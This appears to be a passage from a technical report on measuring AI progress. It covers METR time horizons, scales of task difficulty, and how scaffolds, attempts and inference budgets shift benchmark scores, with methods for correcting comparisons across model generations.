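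In Barry's analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the whole suite and 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks that METR has made public. Nearly all the difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems to which METR assigns a fixed length of eight hours. On one of them, success rose from 0% with Opus 4.5 to 100% with Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this type of optimization problem. Even so, a handful of tasks changed the horizon by the equivalent of about three months of progress at the TH1.1 rate.

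METR accepts that individual horizons are uncertain. Barry calls the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. METR's confidence intervals account for this by resampling the task families and tasks. METR defends the trend mainly by arguing that an unusually easy or hard selection of tasks moves all the models' horizons together, so Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the slope than in any single model's horizon. A commenter on the LessWrong post made a similar argument, citing six years of earlier results and exponential trends on other datasets.

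This defense is strongest for models of similar ability. GPT-4's horizon depends mostly on tasks that take minutes and Opus 4.6's on tasks that take hours, so an odd selection of eight-hour tasks affects Opus 4.6 much more. The long trend would still be hard to explain by task selection, since horizons grew by a factor of 3,300, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. An odd selection could much more easily create a false change in slope over the last few models.

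### The longer tasks of November 2026

By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on its task suite were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations of public models' abilities in work relevant to AI research and development.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR found some capabilities still improving exponentially. The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Random errors in such estimates partly average out over many tasks. But if experts as a group overestimate how long large projects take, the longest horizons will be too long by a similar factor, and the recent trend will be too steep. Nguyen and Fithian add that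 difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond the range they studied. It could flatten again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or rise more steeply.

METR also tested models on work that is hard to grade automatically. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. But the newest models reached "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

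These tasks show that length alone misses much of what makes a task difficult. Kwa and colleagues had already scored their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. The trends over time were similar for more and less messy tasks, which supports the estimates of growth rates. In other fields, human time may not be a usable measure of difficulty at all. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that it correlated poorly with AI success on video understanding, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found it a weak predictor across a broad range of economically useful tasks.

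Human times are also expensive to collect. *BRIDGE* (2026) offers a cheaper substitute. It estimates task difficulty from models' results with two-parameter IRT, fits a line between those difficulties and the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks, and uses the line to predict human times for other tasks. This can fill gaps in a large benchmark, but it reintroduces the circularity because the predicted times depend on which models were tested.

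### Rating what a task demands

Reading the task is another way to judge its difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 rubrics, each describing levels of one demand, such as quantitative reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. A language model reads each question and assigns it a level from 0 to 5 on every rubric.

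A question about a simple percentage buried in a long contract might get a 1 for quantitative reasoning and a 4 for comprehension, while a short but difficult proof might get the reverse. A model's ability on one scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, much like a time horizon, but measured separately for each kind of demand. In the example of the coding task and the legal task, the newer models could improve on one scale but not another, and researchers wouldn't have to decide which task was the better anchor.

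The ratings don't use the tested models' answers, so adding stronger models doesn't change the old ratings. But they do depend on the rater. A newer language model might rate old questions as easier under the same rubric, perhaps because it has seen similar questions in training. The rater in the 2025 study was GPT-4o, which OpenAI is about to retire. Anyone extending the scales after that will first need ratings of a sample of the old questions from both the old and new raters to link their ratings, much as a bridge model links two tests.

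The step from 2 to 3 on a rubric may also differ in size from the step from 3 to 4, and a 3 for reasoning may not be comparable to a 3 for knowledge. Plotting models' results against the levels can reveal a flat stretch, as Nguyen and Fithian's spline did for human time.

### Computing difficulty

A formula gives the difficulty of some puzzles, so nobody has to judge it. Hernández-Orallo's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2000) describes a test made of letter series. In the series a, d, g, j, the next letter is m, because each step skips two letters. Other series interleave two patterns or have steps that change.

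Each program that can generate a series has a total, which is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes to run. The difficulty of the series is the smallest of these totals. A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has a total of 20 + 10 = 30. A 25-bit program that takes 8 steps has a total of 25 + 3 = 28, so the difficulty is 28 unless another program has a lower total. This quantity is called Levin complexity, after the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Because it includes running time, a computer can find it by searching, which is impossible in general for program length alone.

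A tester can generate new series of known difficulty every year, so no individual answer has to stay secret. The difficulties don't depend on any models or people, but they do depend on the programming language, since a rule that is short in one language may be long in another. The tester can handle this by using the same language every year and publishing which one it is.

The formula treats solving a series as a search for the program behind it. People did solve fewer of Hernández-Orallo's series as the computed difficulty rose. But a language model trained on millions of similar puzzles may recognize the pattern without much search, and its score would then be weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar problems. The method also covers only tasks that a short program can generate. There is no comparable calculation for fixing a bug in a large software project or reviewing a contract.

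### What each scale assumes

| Source of difficulty | Main assumption | What can distort comparisons across years |
|---|---|---|
| Models' own results | Tasks keep the same relative difficulty for every group of models | A change in which models take the test |
| Human time | Tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, in regular steps | Different people timed on different tasks, or biased estimates for long tasks |
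| Demand ratings | The rubrics cover what makes tasks hard, and the rater applies them consistently | A new rater |
| Computed complexity | Solving the task requires finding a short program | Training on the same type of puzzle |

Human completion time is the best-supported difficulty scale for measuring progress in software work since 2019, because people have done most of the tasks and the results follow task length fairly closely. Demand ratings suit broad collections of questions that would be impractical to time. Computed difficulty is the most objective scale but also the narrowest, so it works better as a check on the other scales than as a measure of general capability.

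An outside scale fixes t in METR's formula, but h still depends on the setup. METR fits a horizon to an *agent*, meaning a model plus its scaffold. Before each evaluation, its staff choose a scaffold for the model using a small set of practice tasks, and afterward they check whether the token budget was large enough. The resulting horizon is therefore closer to the best score achievable at the time than to a score from a fixed setup. If METR's staff have become better at choosing scaffolds since 2023, some of the growth in h comes from that, even if the task lengths are accurate.

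## How much the setup moves a score

Testers can measure how much the setup affects a score by running one model on one set of tasks and changing only the setup. In such experiments, the effect ranges from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points. Whether an effect matters for a trend depends on how long ordinary progress takes to produce the same change.

### From points to months

Setup effects are better compared in logits (log-odds) than in percentage points, because a one-point change is a larger shift in log-odds near the ends of the scale than in the middle. METR's trend can then be used to convert logits into time. In METR's formula, each doubling of a model's time horizon adds 0.69 × β to its log-odds of success on every task, where β is the slope. With slopes of 0.8 to 1 and the TH1.1 doubling time of 131 days, models gain 0.13 to 0.16 logits a month. At roughly 0.15 logits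 a month, a setup effect of 0.6 logits equals four months of progress.

CORE-Bench gives a similar rate. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* ran GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.4 (March 2026) in the same scaffold at the same effort level. They scored 84.6% and 94.9%, a gain of 0.17 logits a month, though the difference is only four tasks out of 39. Ho and colleagues' trend is slower, at about 1.1 logits a year on a benchmark with a slope of 2. At that rate, every setup effect would be worth about 1.6 times as many months.

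### Prompts and answer formats

There is less evidence on prompts than on scaffolds, and much of it comes from reading logs. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs, and used a language model to search some of the logs for problems. The prompt for one benchmark, AssistantBench, includes an instruction not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but withheld an answer because of uncertainty about whether the information was sufficient. It scored 7.3%, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 16.7%.

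Under the same benchmark's rules, a model should leave the answer blank when it can't find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to give an answer and flag it as unsuccessful. Some models explained why they were abstaining, and the benchmark scored the explanation as a wrong answer. These logs show how wording lowers scores, but not how many points a better prompt would recover.

The answer format may matter more than the wording. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, the 62,808 runs behind *Safety Under Scaffolding* showed only small scaffold effects once the format stayed the same. The choice of grader can also change a ranking. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) cites a web-agent benchmark on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first based on human experts' labels, but GPT-4o ranked first based on labels from a GPT-4o-mini judge.

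Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reported GPQA Diamond score and Epoch AI's own result differ by ten points, and the difference is unexplained. It equals roughly 0.42 logits, or about three months of progress.

### Scaffolds and tools

*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Kapoor and colleagues for the finding that the choice of scaffold can affect scores as much as the choice of model. The tables in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* support this on one benchmark and partly support it on another.

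SWE-bench Verified Mini is a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. Kapoor and colleagues ran 13 model settings on it (some models appear at two levels of reasoning), both in SWE-Agent, a scaffold made for such tasks, and in a generalist scaffold of their own. The median difference between the two scaffolds was 24 points. Within SWE-Agent, ten of the 13 settings scored between 44% and 54%, so for most of them the scaffold mattered more than the model. The model o3 scored 46% in SWE-Agent but 0% in the generalist scaffold, almost certainly because o3 and that scaffold were a poor fit. A developer would notice this problem and fix it before publishing.

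The second is GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and reading files. Each of nine model settings ran in two scaffolds, and the median difference between scaffolds was 10 points. Within one scaffold, the median difference between two settings was 15 to 18 points, so the model usually mattered more than the scaffold. But at the extremes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with high reasoning scored 64.2% in the generalist scaffold and 35.8% in Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, a gap of 1.2 logits or eight months. Claude Opus 4 scored 30.3% in the generalist scaffold and 57.6% in Open Deep Research, so neither scaffold was better for every model.

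Public leaderboard data look similar. On SWE-bench Verified, *Coding Agents Have Converged* found that scores for the same model spanned a median of 15.6 points across scaffolds, while scores in the same scaffold spanned a median of 12 points across models. Resubmitting the same combination later moved the score by a median of 5.4 points. In the paper's fit of separate scaffold and model effects, the scaffold effects covered a range 0.78 times as wide as the model effects. The fit explains 99% of the variation, but a close fit is expected because it estimates 16 numbers from 20 scores.

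Leaderboard teams choose their own combinations, which makes a planned experiment more useful. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* registered its hypotheses in advance and ran five recent models in three scaffolds, with 139 questions and three attempts at each. The scaffolds were:

- ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again
- a version with separate planner, actor and rater roles
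- a version that writes a whole plan before carrying it out

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role setup. The difference is 1.4 logits, equivalent to more than nine months of progress. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points across setups.

The 28-point gap for Opus excludes runs that hit a software error on Anthropic's side. Counting those runs as failures cuts the gap to 14 points. The error arose when a model fetched web pages, so excluding those runs may also have removed some harder questions. ReAct also had no text editor and used a different web tool from the other two scaffolds. Those two had identical tools and gave Opus almost the same advantage over ReAct, 1.20 and 1.29 logits, so much of the gap may come from the tools.

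One gap on CORE-Bench is even larger, with GPT-5.4 scoring 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex CLI but 51.3% in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold. That is a difference of 2.9 logits, or 19 months. Anyone who had tested GPT-5 in Codex CLI and GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent would have concluded that OpenAI's models got much worse in seven months. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent, so the scaffold is not bad in general.

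Sometimes the scaffold hardly matters. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding scaffolds with METR's defaults. Neither company's scaffold gave a longer time horizon than the defaults, at least for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. This fits the modest differences between Vivaria and Inspect.

The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, lists SWE-bench scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds, but only 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, though the second range covers fewer scaffolds and mixes two models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* had predicted that sensitivity to the scaffold would shrink as capability rose. Among Anthropic's models, sensitivity did shrink on the easier questions, but on the harder ones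 the strongest model had the largest gap between scaffolds.

### The number of attempts

Averaging five runs makes a score more precise without raising it. Pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k runs succeeds, raises scores, often by a lot. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, pass@4 was 17.7 to 20.4 points higher than pass@1. Starting from 50%, that would be 0.7 to 0.9 logits, or five to six months of progress.

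Four independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would give a pass@4 of 94%. The actual gain is much smaller because a model tends to fail the same tasks every time.

Testers can also let a model submit several answers within one run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested this with six models in one scaffold on five benchmarks, with five runs per task under each of two conditions. In one condition, the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct. In the other, it only confirmed that the answer had been saved. A run counted as a success if any submission was correct.

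On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. The gain with feedback, from about 24% to 50%, is 1.1 logits, equivalent to seven months of progress. The gain without feedback is equivalent to about three months. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16 points with feedback and 12.7 without it, so feedback made less difference there. Such feedback is realistic for a programmer who can run tests, but less so for someone asking an expert question with no answer key.

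Splitting a fixed number of tokens across ten separate runs also raised the average score on all five benchmarks. The gain was 18.9 points (about five months) on Humanity's Last Exam, 6.3 points (about two months) on Terminal-Bench and 2.8 points (about one month) on SWE-Bench Pro.

### The inference budget

The same study measured how much models gained when the token limit rose from a typical published level to a much larger one:

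| Benchmark | Token limits compared | Average gain, points | Approximate months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 and 5 million | 11.9 | 3.5 |
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million and 10 million | 11.7 | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million and 10 million | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million and 30 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

These gains overlap with those from resubmission, since a model needs tokens to try again. They also depend on the starting token limit. The Terminal-Bench row starts at the top of the range that testers normally use, which is 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 and 10 million tokens. Slightly lowering a limit that doesn't hurt scores can therefore reduce them substantially.

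More reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting failed to improve accuracy in 21 of them. On an airline customer service test, Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy fell from 54% to 32% at the higher setting. However, the "high" setting for Anthropic's models was 4,096 tokens, far below the budgets in the table.

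Even the ranking of models can depend on the token limit. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) ran four models at seven limits between 64 and 4,096 tokens, and the best model changed with the limit. The models were small and the questions were short, but the 56,476 runs used no random sampling, so random variation in the outputs can't explain the changes.

### Do newer models gain more from a larger budget?

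If extra budget added the same number of logits to every model's score, the trend's slope would not change, and a tester could correct for the larger budget by subtracting a constant from each logit score. The same effect can look uneven in percentages. Adding half a logit raises a weak model's score from 10% to 15% and a stronger model's from 50% to 62%. A larger gain in percentage points is therefore not enough to show that a newer model uses the budget better.

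AISI's time horizons avoid this problem, because a constant effect in logits would multiply every horizon by the same factor if the slopes were equal. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the leading models' 80% horizon sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger limit, so the factor has been growing.

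AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens. If that rate held over the past year, horizons grew sixfold at the small limit and 17-fold at the large one. The extra tokens would then have multiplied the horizon of a leading model from a year ago by about 2.4, compared with seven today.

The sevenfold gain equals 13 months of progress at the 4.7-month doubling time, but only eight months if the rate is 60% faster. The number of months a budget adds therefore depends on the budget used to measure the trend. The 14-hour figure is less certain than the rest because, according to AISI, the longest task in the suite is 12 hours.

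The growth plausibly comes from how many tokens long tasks need. AISI found that the tokens an AI agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a task takes a person, and an hour-long task takes millions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Older models would have failed most of those anyway, so the limit barely lowers their scores, but it stops newer models from finishing tasks they otherwise could.

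*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 at the same budgets and found a similar pattern across generations. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of their successors. The newer models' advantage came mainly from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and less from using fewer tokens.

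The pattern isn't universal. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier study of two simulated cyberattacks, found that performance rose with the logarithm of the budget, with no plateau. In later data on one of those attacks, the oldest and newest of five models did level off. The oldest probably couldn't get any further, and the newest had already completed most of the steps.

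*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave four Qwen models of different sizes 50 million tokens each on a packing puzzle. The larger models reached their plateau sooner, but all four ended with similar best scores. Since the models belong to one family, this tests size more than release date.

Extra attempts may even favor older models. On all five benchmarks in the AISI-led study, newer models tended to gain less from splitting their budget between ten runs. With only six models, even the strongest of these correlations falls just short of statistical significance, and the five results aren't independent. The trend is plausible, though, because a model that usually succeeds in one long run has less to gain from starting again.

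Subtracting a constant from every score cannot correct for a larger budget if newer models gain more from it. Suppose the extra budget adds 0.3 logits to an old model's score and 1 logit to a new model's, and the new model leads by 2 logits at the small budget. At the large budget it leads by 2.7 logits, and subtracting the same amount from both scores leaves that gap unchanged. Both gaps are valid fixed-setup comparisons, and each measures progress at its own budget.

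### Which differences matter for a trend

Setup differences that vary at random from model to model add scatter to a trend, but the scatter partly averages out. A setup that improves over time does more harm, because the improvement looks like progress in the models.

If two models came out T months apart, and the later one had a setup worth m extra months, the measured growth rate is too high by a fraction m/T:

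| Advantage of the later setup | Models 6 months apart | Models 36 months apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 months (larger budget on SWE-Bench Pro) | 2% | 0.3% |
| 3 months (larger budget on FrontierMath) | 50% | 8% |
| 8 months (better GAIA scaffold for Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 133% | 22% |
| 19 months (better CORE-Bench scaffold for GPT-5.4) | 317% | 53% |

The effect in the first row is noise, because resubmitting the same combination to SWE-bench Verified typically moves a score by about a month and a half's worth of progress, and smaller effects are hard to detect. An error of three months is tolerable in a trend over three years, but it can invalidate a comparison between two consecutive releases. An error of eight months would be serious even over three years, since it could produce most of the 26% rise in growth rate between METR's two task suites. The last row is an extreme case, not a typical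 error.

A test for acceleration is more easily distorted than an estimate of long-run growth, because it compares slopes over shorter periods. If better elicitation added the equivalent of three months of progress in the second half of a two-year record, that half's apparent growth would rise by a quarter.

### Effort that leaves no record

An experiment can only compare setups that someone has tried, and the range of scores tends to widen as people try more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in nine scaffolds, with scores from 33.6% to 63.4%. Three submissions that paired it with the same team's scaffold scored 39.6%, 55.4% and 62.8%. A tester who had seen only the first could not have known that another would score 23 points higher. Likewise, the best setup for a 2026 model may be one that nobody has built yet.

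The controlled experiments also lack older models. The AISI-led study starts with models from April 2025, and *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* includes only recent ones. None of the experiments tests a 2023 model and a 2026 model across the same range of budgets and scaffolds. The claim that newer models gain more from extra budget is therefore based on a year or two of releases, and we can only guess whether it holds as far back as GPT-4.

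The survey of scaffolds found that companies consistently report higher scores than the best open-source results, by 2 to 4% for recent Claude and Gemini models. It attributes the gap to prompts, selection among candidate answers and extra compute. That is plausible, but the companies' scaffolds are private, so outsiders can't rule out other causes.

Published records rarely describe the setup in enough detail to compare scores. Of 61 sources that the AISI-led study checked for its benchmarks, 69% gave no token limit, 93% no cost limit and 46% no number of submissions per run. Staff time is seldom recorded, though *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time horizon study and did less for the rest. A developer may spend far longer on a flagship model, or train it in the scaffold used for the test,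 and publish only the final percentage.

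## Correcting for unequal elicitation effort

When one score took much more elicitation effort than another, a researcher can rerun some of the tests or estimate what the missing runs would have shown. New runs are better evidence but usually require a working copy of the old model.

### One setup for every model

The simplest correction is to run every model with the same prompt, scaffold and budget. Terminal-Bench 2.0 does this by running every model in a scaffold called Terminus 2. It also reports the results that other teams get in scaffolds of their choice.

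The same setup may suit some models better than others. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, show how much this matters even without tools. They tested 56 base models (models without later training to follow instructions) on two question sets, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, using two formats. In one format, the model's answer is the option it rates as the most probable continuation of the text. The other format lists all the options and asks the model to pick one.

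In the first format, models trained after November 2023 did about as well as older models trained with the same amount of compute. In the second, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. Both formats are common and reasonable, so a tester who used only one would have found either no progress or a large gain, depending on the choice. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, which raised their scores only in the second format.

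A developer's own scaffold doesn't always get the best score from its model. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.5 does better in Terminus 2 and at least three other scaffolds than in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold.

Some benchmarks avoid differences between scaffolds by not using one. On LiveCodeBench, a model reads a programming problem and writes the solution directly. Testing conditions can still differ. Meng and colleagues found that most older models had ten attempts at each problem while reasoning models had one, which mainly makes the newer scores noisier. The larger drawback is that a benchmark without tools can't measure how well models use them.

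This is another reason to report a fixed-setup gain under at least two setups, and to choose them before seeing any results.

### Running old models again

To estimate an old model's updated score, a tester tunes the prompt and scaffold separately for the old and new models on practice tasks, then runs both models on the real test.

Re-eliciting an older model can produce a score very different from the published one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) gives an early example from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. GPT-3.5 running in LATS, a scaffold that explores many possible solutions and learns from failed ones, outperformed GPT-4 with only a few-shot prompt. This doesn't make GPT-3.5 the better model, since GPT-4 might gain just as much from LATS. The comparison is still unfair if only the older model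 is re-elicited.

The method assumes that testers try equally hard with both models, which is difficult to arrange. They know how the current model behaves and may have forgotten how the old one did. They may also give up on the old model too soon, because many techniques do little for weaker models. Davidson and colleagues note that few-shot examples and chain-of-thought prompting both helped large models more than small ones. If a new scaffold adds nothing to an old model's score, the model may be too weak to use it, or the tester may have written the tool instructions badly.

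Testers could make elicitation effort more comparable with a stopping rule, such as tuning each model until three rounds of changes in a row fail to improve its practice score. Spending equal hours on each model would be simpler but less fair, since an unfamiliar model may need more time.

Evaluators also need to check the logs to see whether the model used its tools. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task that looked ideal for testing a tool, but an agent worked on it for 41 turns without calling the tool. If an old model ignores the search tool in a new scaffold, its score doesn't measure how much search would have helped.

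### Curves of score against cost

Neither of these methods settles which budget to use, and the size of the gain often depends on it. Testers can run each model at several budgets and compare whole curves. In this invented example, the columns are spending limits per task:

| | $0.10 | $1 | $10 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 30% | 35% | 36% |
| New model | 22% | 40% | 58% | 70% |

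Suppose the old model's published score used the $1 limit and the new model's used the $100 limit. The published gain is 40 points, from 30% to 70%. The gain is 10 points if both models use the $1 limit and 34 points if both use the $100 limit.

The curves also show how much cheaper a given score has become. The old model needs $10 to reach 35%. Interpolation on a logarithmic scale puts the new model's cost for the same score at about $0.53, or 19 times less. We can't calculate this ratio for 58%, because the old model doesn't reach that score at any budget in the table.

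If the spending limit simply stops a run, testers can do one long run per task instead of a separate run at each limit. They record how much the model had spent when it solved each task and use that to calculate the scores at every smaller limit. This doesn't work if the model knows its limit and paces itself, because a model with a $1 limit would then behave differently than it would during the first dollar of a $100 run.

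The comparison also depends on whether budgets are measured in dollars or tokens. Dollar prices can change while the model stays the same, and a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. If testers record both the tokens used and the prices on the day of the test, later readers can use either measure. Each curve also covers only one scaffold, and the best scaffold at $1 may not be the best at $100, so testers would need to take the highest curve at each budget for the updated score.

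Comparisons should account for inference compute, as LATS shows. Davidson and colleagues estimate that LATS increased inference compute about 80-fold on HumanEval, so GPT-3.5's win over GPT-4 came from much more computation per problem as well as a better method.

### Putting the scaffold and budget into the equation

If the old model is no longer available, a statistical model may be able to estimate the missing scores. The Rasch formula, P = σ(C − D), has no term for the setup, but a researcher can split ability C into parts:

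C = model effect + scaffold effect + b × log(budget)

Here b is the effect of the budget. With natural logarithms and b = 0.3, a tenfold increase in budget adds 0.69 logits. To compare two models fairly, the researcher estimates these effects from the available runs and predicts what both models would score with the same scaffold and budget.

To separate model effects from scaffold effects, at least one model must have run in both scaffolds or, if there are more than two, a chain of shared models must connect them all. If old models ran only in scaffold X and new models only in scaffold Y, adding 1 logit to every new model's effect and subtracting 1 from Y's effect changes no prediction, so we can't tell from the data whether the models or the scaffold improved. Ten models and four scaffolds need at least 13 connected model-scaffold combinations, and exactly 13 would leave none to check whether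 the effects are additive.

Estimating the budget effect b requires budgets that vary independently of the models. If every old model had 1 million tokens and every new one had 10 million, b can't be separated from the models' improvement. Running one model in one scaffold at two budgets solves this if b is the same for every model. If newer models gain more from extra tokens, as the AISI-led study suggests, b has to be estimated separately for each model, using runs at two or more budgets.

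The equation also assumes that a better scaffold adds the same number of logits to every model. In the earlier invented example, it doesn't. The new setup raised the new model's score from 40% to 70%, a gain of 1.25 logits. Adding the same gain to the old model's 20% gives an estimate of 47% in the new setup, but the true figure was 35%. The estimated gap between the models would then be 23 points instead of 35. So if newer models benefit more from better setups, this correction makes progress look too slow.

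### Separating models from scaffolds on coding benchmarks

Ge and colleagues fitted a version of this equation, without a budget term, to public results from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, which tests software optimization. They could link the leaderboards because individual models and scaffolds appear on more than one, although the same combination of model and scaffold rarely does.

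To test the equation, they hid all the results for some combinations of model and scaffold, then predicted them from the separate effects of each. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions scored 0.930, compared with 0.852 using only each task's average success rate and 0.949 for a standard fit that had seen all the results.

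The equation therefore predicts new combinations well, but this is weaker evidence that the effects add up than it seems. In another test, adding the two effects gave an AUC of 0.939, while using only the larger or only the smaller gave 0.937. The test therefore barely distinguishes between very different assumptions about how scaffolds work. Letting each model have its own sensitivity to scaffolds didn't improve the predictions, though a test this insensitive could easily miss such differences.

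Ge and colleagues also compared the model effects with abilities estimated only from Terminus 2 runs and found a correlation of 0.974. However, the two estimates share much of their evidence, because the full data included the Terminus 2 runs and averaged only about three scaffolds per model. The researchers suggest that the small number of scaffolds may explain the close match.

The fitted values allow a rough split of the progress since Claude 2. One of the scaffolds is RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), where a search selects the text to put in the prompt, as in the 2023 SWE-bench setup. Another is mini-SWE-agent, which lets a model work in steps. On a SWE-bench Verified task of average difficulty, the fitted effects imply these chances of success:

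| | RAG | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 0.7% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 98% |

The total gain from the top left to the bottom right is 8.7 logits, of which 6.2 come from the model and 2.5 from the scaffold. On this estimate, the better model accounts for about 70% of the improvement.

But the fit's estimate of 78% for Opus 4.6 with RAG is hard to believe. In the 2023 RAG setup, the search missed every relevant file in about 65% of tasks, and no model can reliably fix code it hasn't seen. If Opus 4.6 would score far lower with RAG, then switching to mini-SWE-agent helps it by much more than the fit's 2.5 logits, and the fit does not cleanly separate the effects of model and scaffold.

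Many of the scaffold effects are also uncertain, because 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once in the data. Ge and colleagues found that scaffolds whose only test used a strong model tended to get high estimates, which suggests that some of the model's ability was attributed to the scaffold. They also warn that the effects may stop being additive as developers train more models for particular scaffolds.

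A planned experiment would give better data than leaderboards. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) presents Corral, a set of scientific tasks on which the researchers vary the model and the scaffold independently. Testing every combination lets them measure the contribution of each directly. Including a few older models would make such an experiment much more useful for comparisons across years.

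### Counting elicitation as training compute

Davidson and colleagues proposed converting elicitation gains into the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times more training compute would have raised the score by the same amount. To calculate it, a researcher:

1. Measures a model's score without the technique.
2. Measures its score with the technique.
3. Estimates how much training compute a model would need to reach the second score without the technique.
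4. Divides that by the compute actually used.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" uses Google's PaLM models to estimate the compute-equivalent gain from chain-of-thought prompting, meaning how many times more training compute would produce the same improvement. On GSM8K, prompting the 62-billion-parameter model to reason step by step helped more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter model. Google trained both on 780 billion tokens, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size. The larger model used 540/62 = 8.7 times as much, so the compute-equivalent gain is about 9 or more.

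Gains in this unit can be roughly converted into time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a ninefold gain equals about a year and a half of growth in compute, but less time in overall progress, because training methods were improving too.

The gain depends heavily on the task. Toolformer is a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this improved its scores on tests of facts and arithmetic as much as multiplying its training compute by more than 20 would have, but did not improve its translation. They base the first estimate on Toolformer beating GPT-3, which used about 20 times as much training compute. The two models come from different families, so other differences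 between them may explain some of that gain. For chain-of-thought prompting, the estimated gains were smaller for newer models than for PaLM. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single figure.

The measure also leaves out the compute needed to run a model. Having a second model rate 100 candidate answers and submit the best has a compute-equivalent gain above 26 on a mathematics test, not far from Toolformer's. But it multiplies inference compute by about 200, while Toolformer leaves it unchanged. Some gains can't be expressed in this unit at all. For example, no amount of training compute would let a model play Minecraft without a way to act in the game.

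Later work has mostly applied the idea to training methods. Gundlach and colleagues replaced the single number with a function of compute, because the gain can grow with scale. In their experiments on small models, the Transformer (the design behind current language models) needed about 8 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach one level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Gains from different techniques also overlapped, so the measured total was 7.9 rather than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

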